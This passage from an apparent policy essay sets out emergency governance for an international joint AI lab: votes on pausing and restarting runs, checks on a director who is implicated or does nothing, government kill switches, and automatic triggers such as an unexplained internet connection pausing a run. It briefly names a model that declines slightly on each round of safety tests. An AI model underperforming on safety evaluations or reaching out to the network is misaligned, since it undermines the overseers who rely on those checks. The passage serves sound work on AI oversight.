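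A better compromise is to use each default for different work. The run in which the fault appeared would stay paused until a simple majority voted to resume it. Every other project that the director had stopped as a precaution would resume after seven days unless a simple majority voted to keep it paused. The director could then pause work widely without risking a months-long shutdown of the whole lab, and nobody could restart the suspect run by stalling a vote. While any pause lasted, the council would have to meet every two weeks and publish how each member voted, which would make it embarrassing for members to keep work paused to extract concessions.

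This compromise depends on votes being spread fairly evenly. Under the shares in Forethought's plan, the United States could lift or extend any pause by itself, so the default would matter only if it did not vote. Founders could instead classify a restart after a serious incident as a major decision. Either the United States or any four of the nine founders could then keep the lab closed. The founders would have to choose between the risk that one government restarts the lab too early and the risk that a minority keeps it closed permanently. Dangerous rivals would make the second risk harder to accept.

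### A director who is implicated or does nothing

These rules would fail if the director had caused the incident. She might have ordered staff to switch off a safeguard to save time, or might be secretly helping one government obtain the model. She could then use her emergency powers to cut off the investigators and call it a security measure.

The blueprint by Petropoulos and colleagues includes a Director of Security, who would help ensure that staff follow the safety rules. But the Executive Director could dismiss that person, so the job would offer little protection against the Executive Director's own misconduct. The blueprint's Scaling and Deployment Board would be a better check because its independent experts would be outside the director's authority. As proposed, the board would only give advice and audit the lab's safety, but founders could also give its chair the same power as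 the director to pause work, cut network access and alert members, along with the right to call the council. Two people who can each stop a run will cause more false alarms than one, but a short pause does little harm and neither of them could order a restart.

Forethought's kill switches would provide another check, since each of nine governments could act against a director who had gone wrong. But any of them could also use its switch to threaten the project during a trade dispute. If founders want such switches, anyone who uses one should have the same duties as the director, including notice within two hours and a council meeting within 48 hours.

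A director whose own decisions are in question should step aside from the investigation immediately and automatically, so that doing so does not imply guilt. Her deputy would hold only the protective powers. A hostile government could accuse her merely to remove her, so the suspension should lapse after seven days unless the council votes to extend it. Letting it lapse is safer here because the preserved records are in another country and only the council can order a restart, which limits the damage a director could do by returning too early.

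A director who fails to act is harder to catch than one who oversteps. A duty to act does not solve this if the director decides when it applies. The IEA's secretariat has such a duty, yet the agency announced no finding in March 2026. A joint lab should tie emergency action to facts that software or a junior engineer can check. For example, an unexplained connection to the internet would pause the run after 30 minutes even if the director did nothing. In the first hours, she could cancel the pause only by proving that the alarm was false, and she would have to send the council her proof.

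Automatic triggers work for dangers that the founders can measure, but they would miss slower ones, such as a model that does a little worse on each round of safety tests while everyone assumes the next version will fix it. For these, any three member states or the expert board should be able to demand a council meeting within 48 hours. Staff should be able to write directly to the council's chair without the director's permission, so that their superiors cannot hold back a warning, as senior UN officials did over Sri Lanka.
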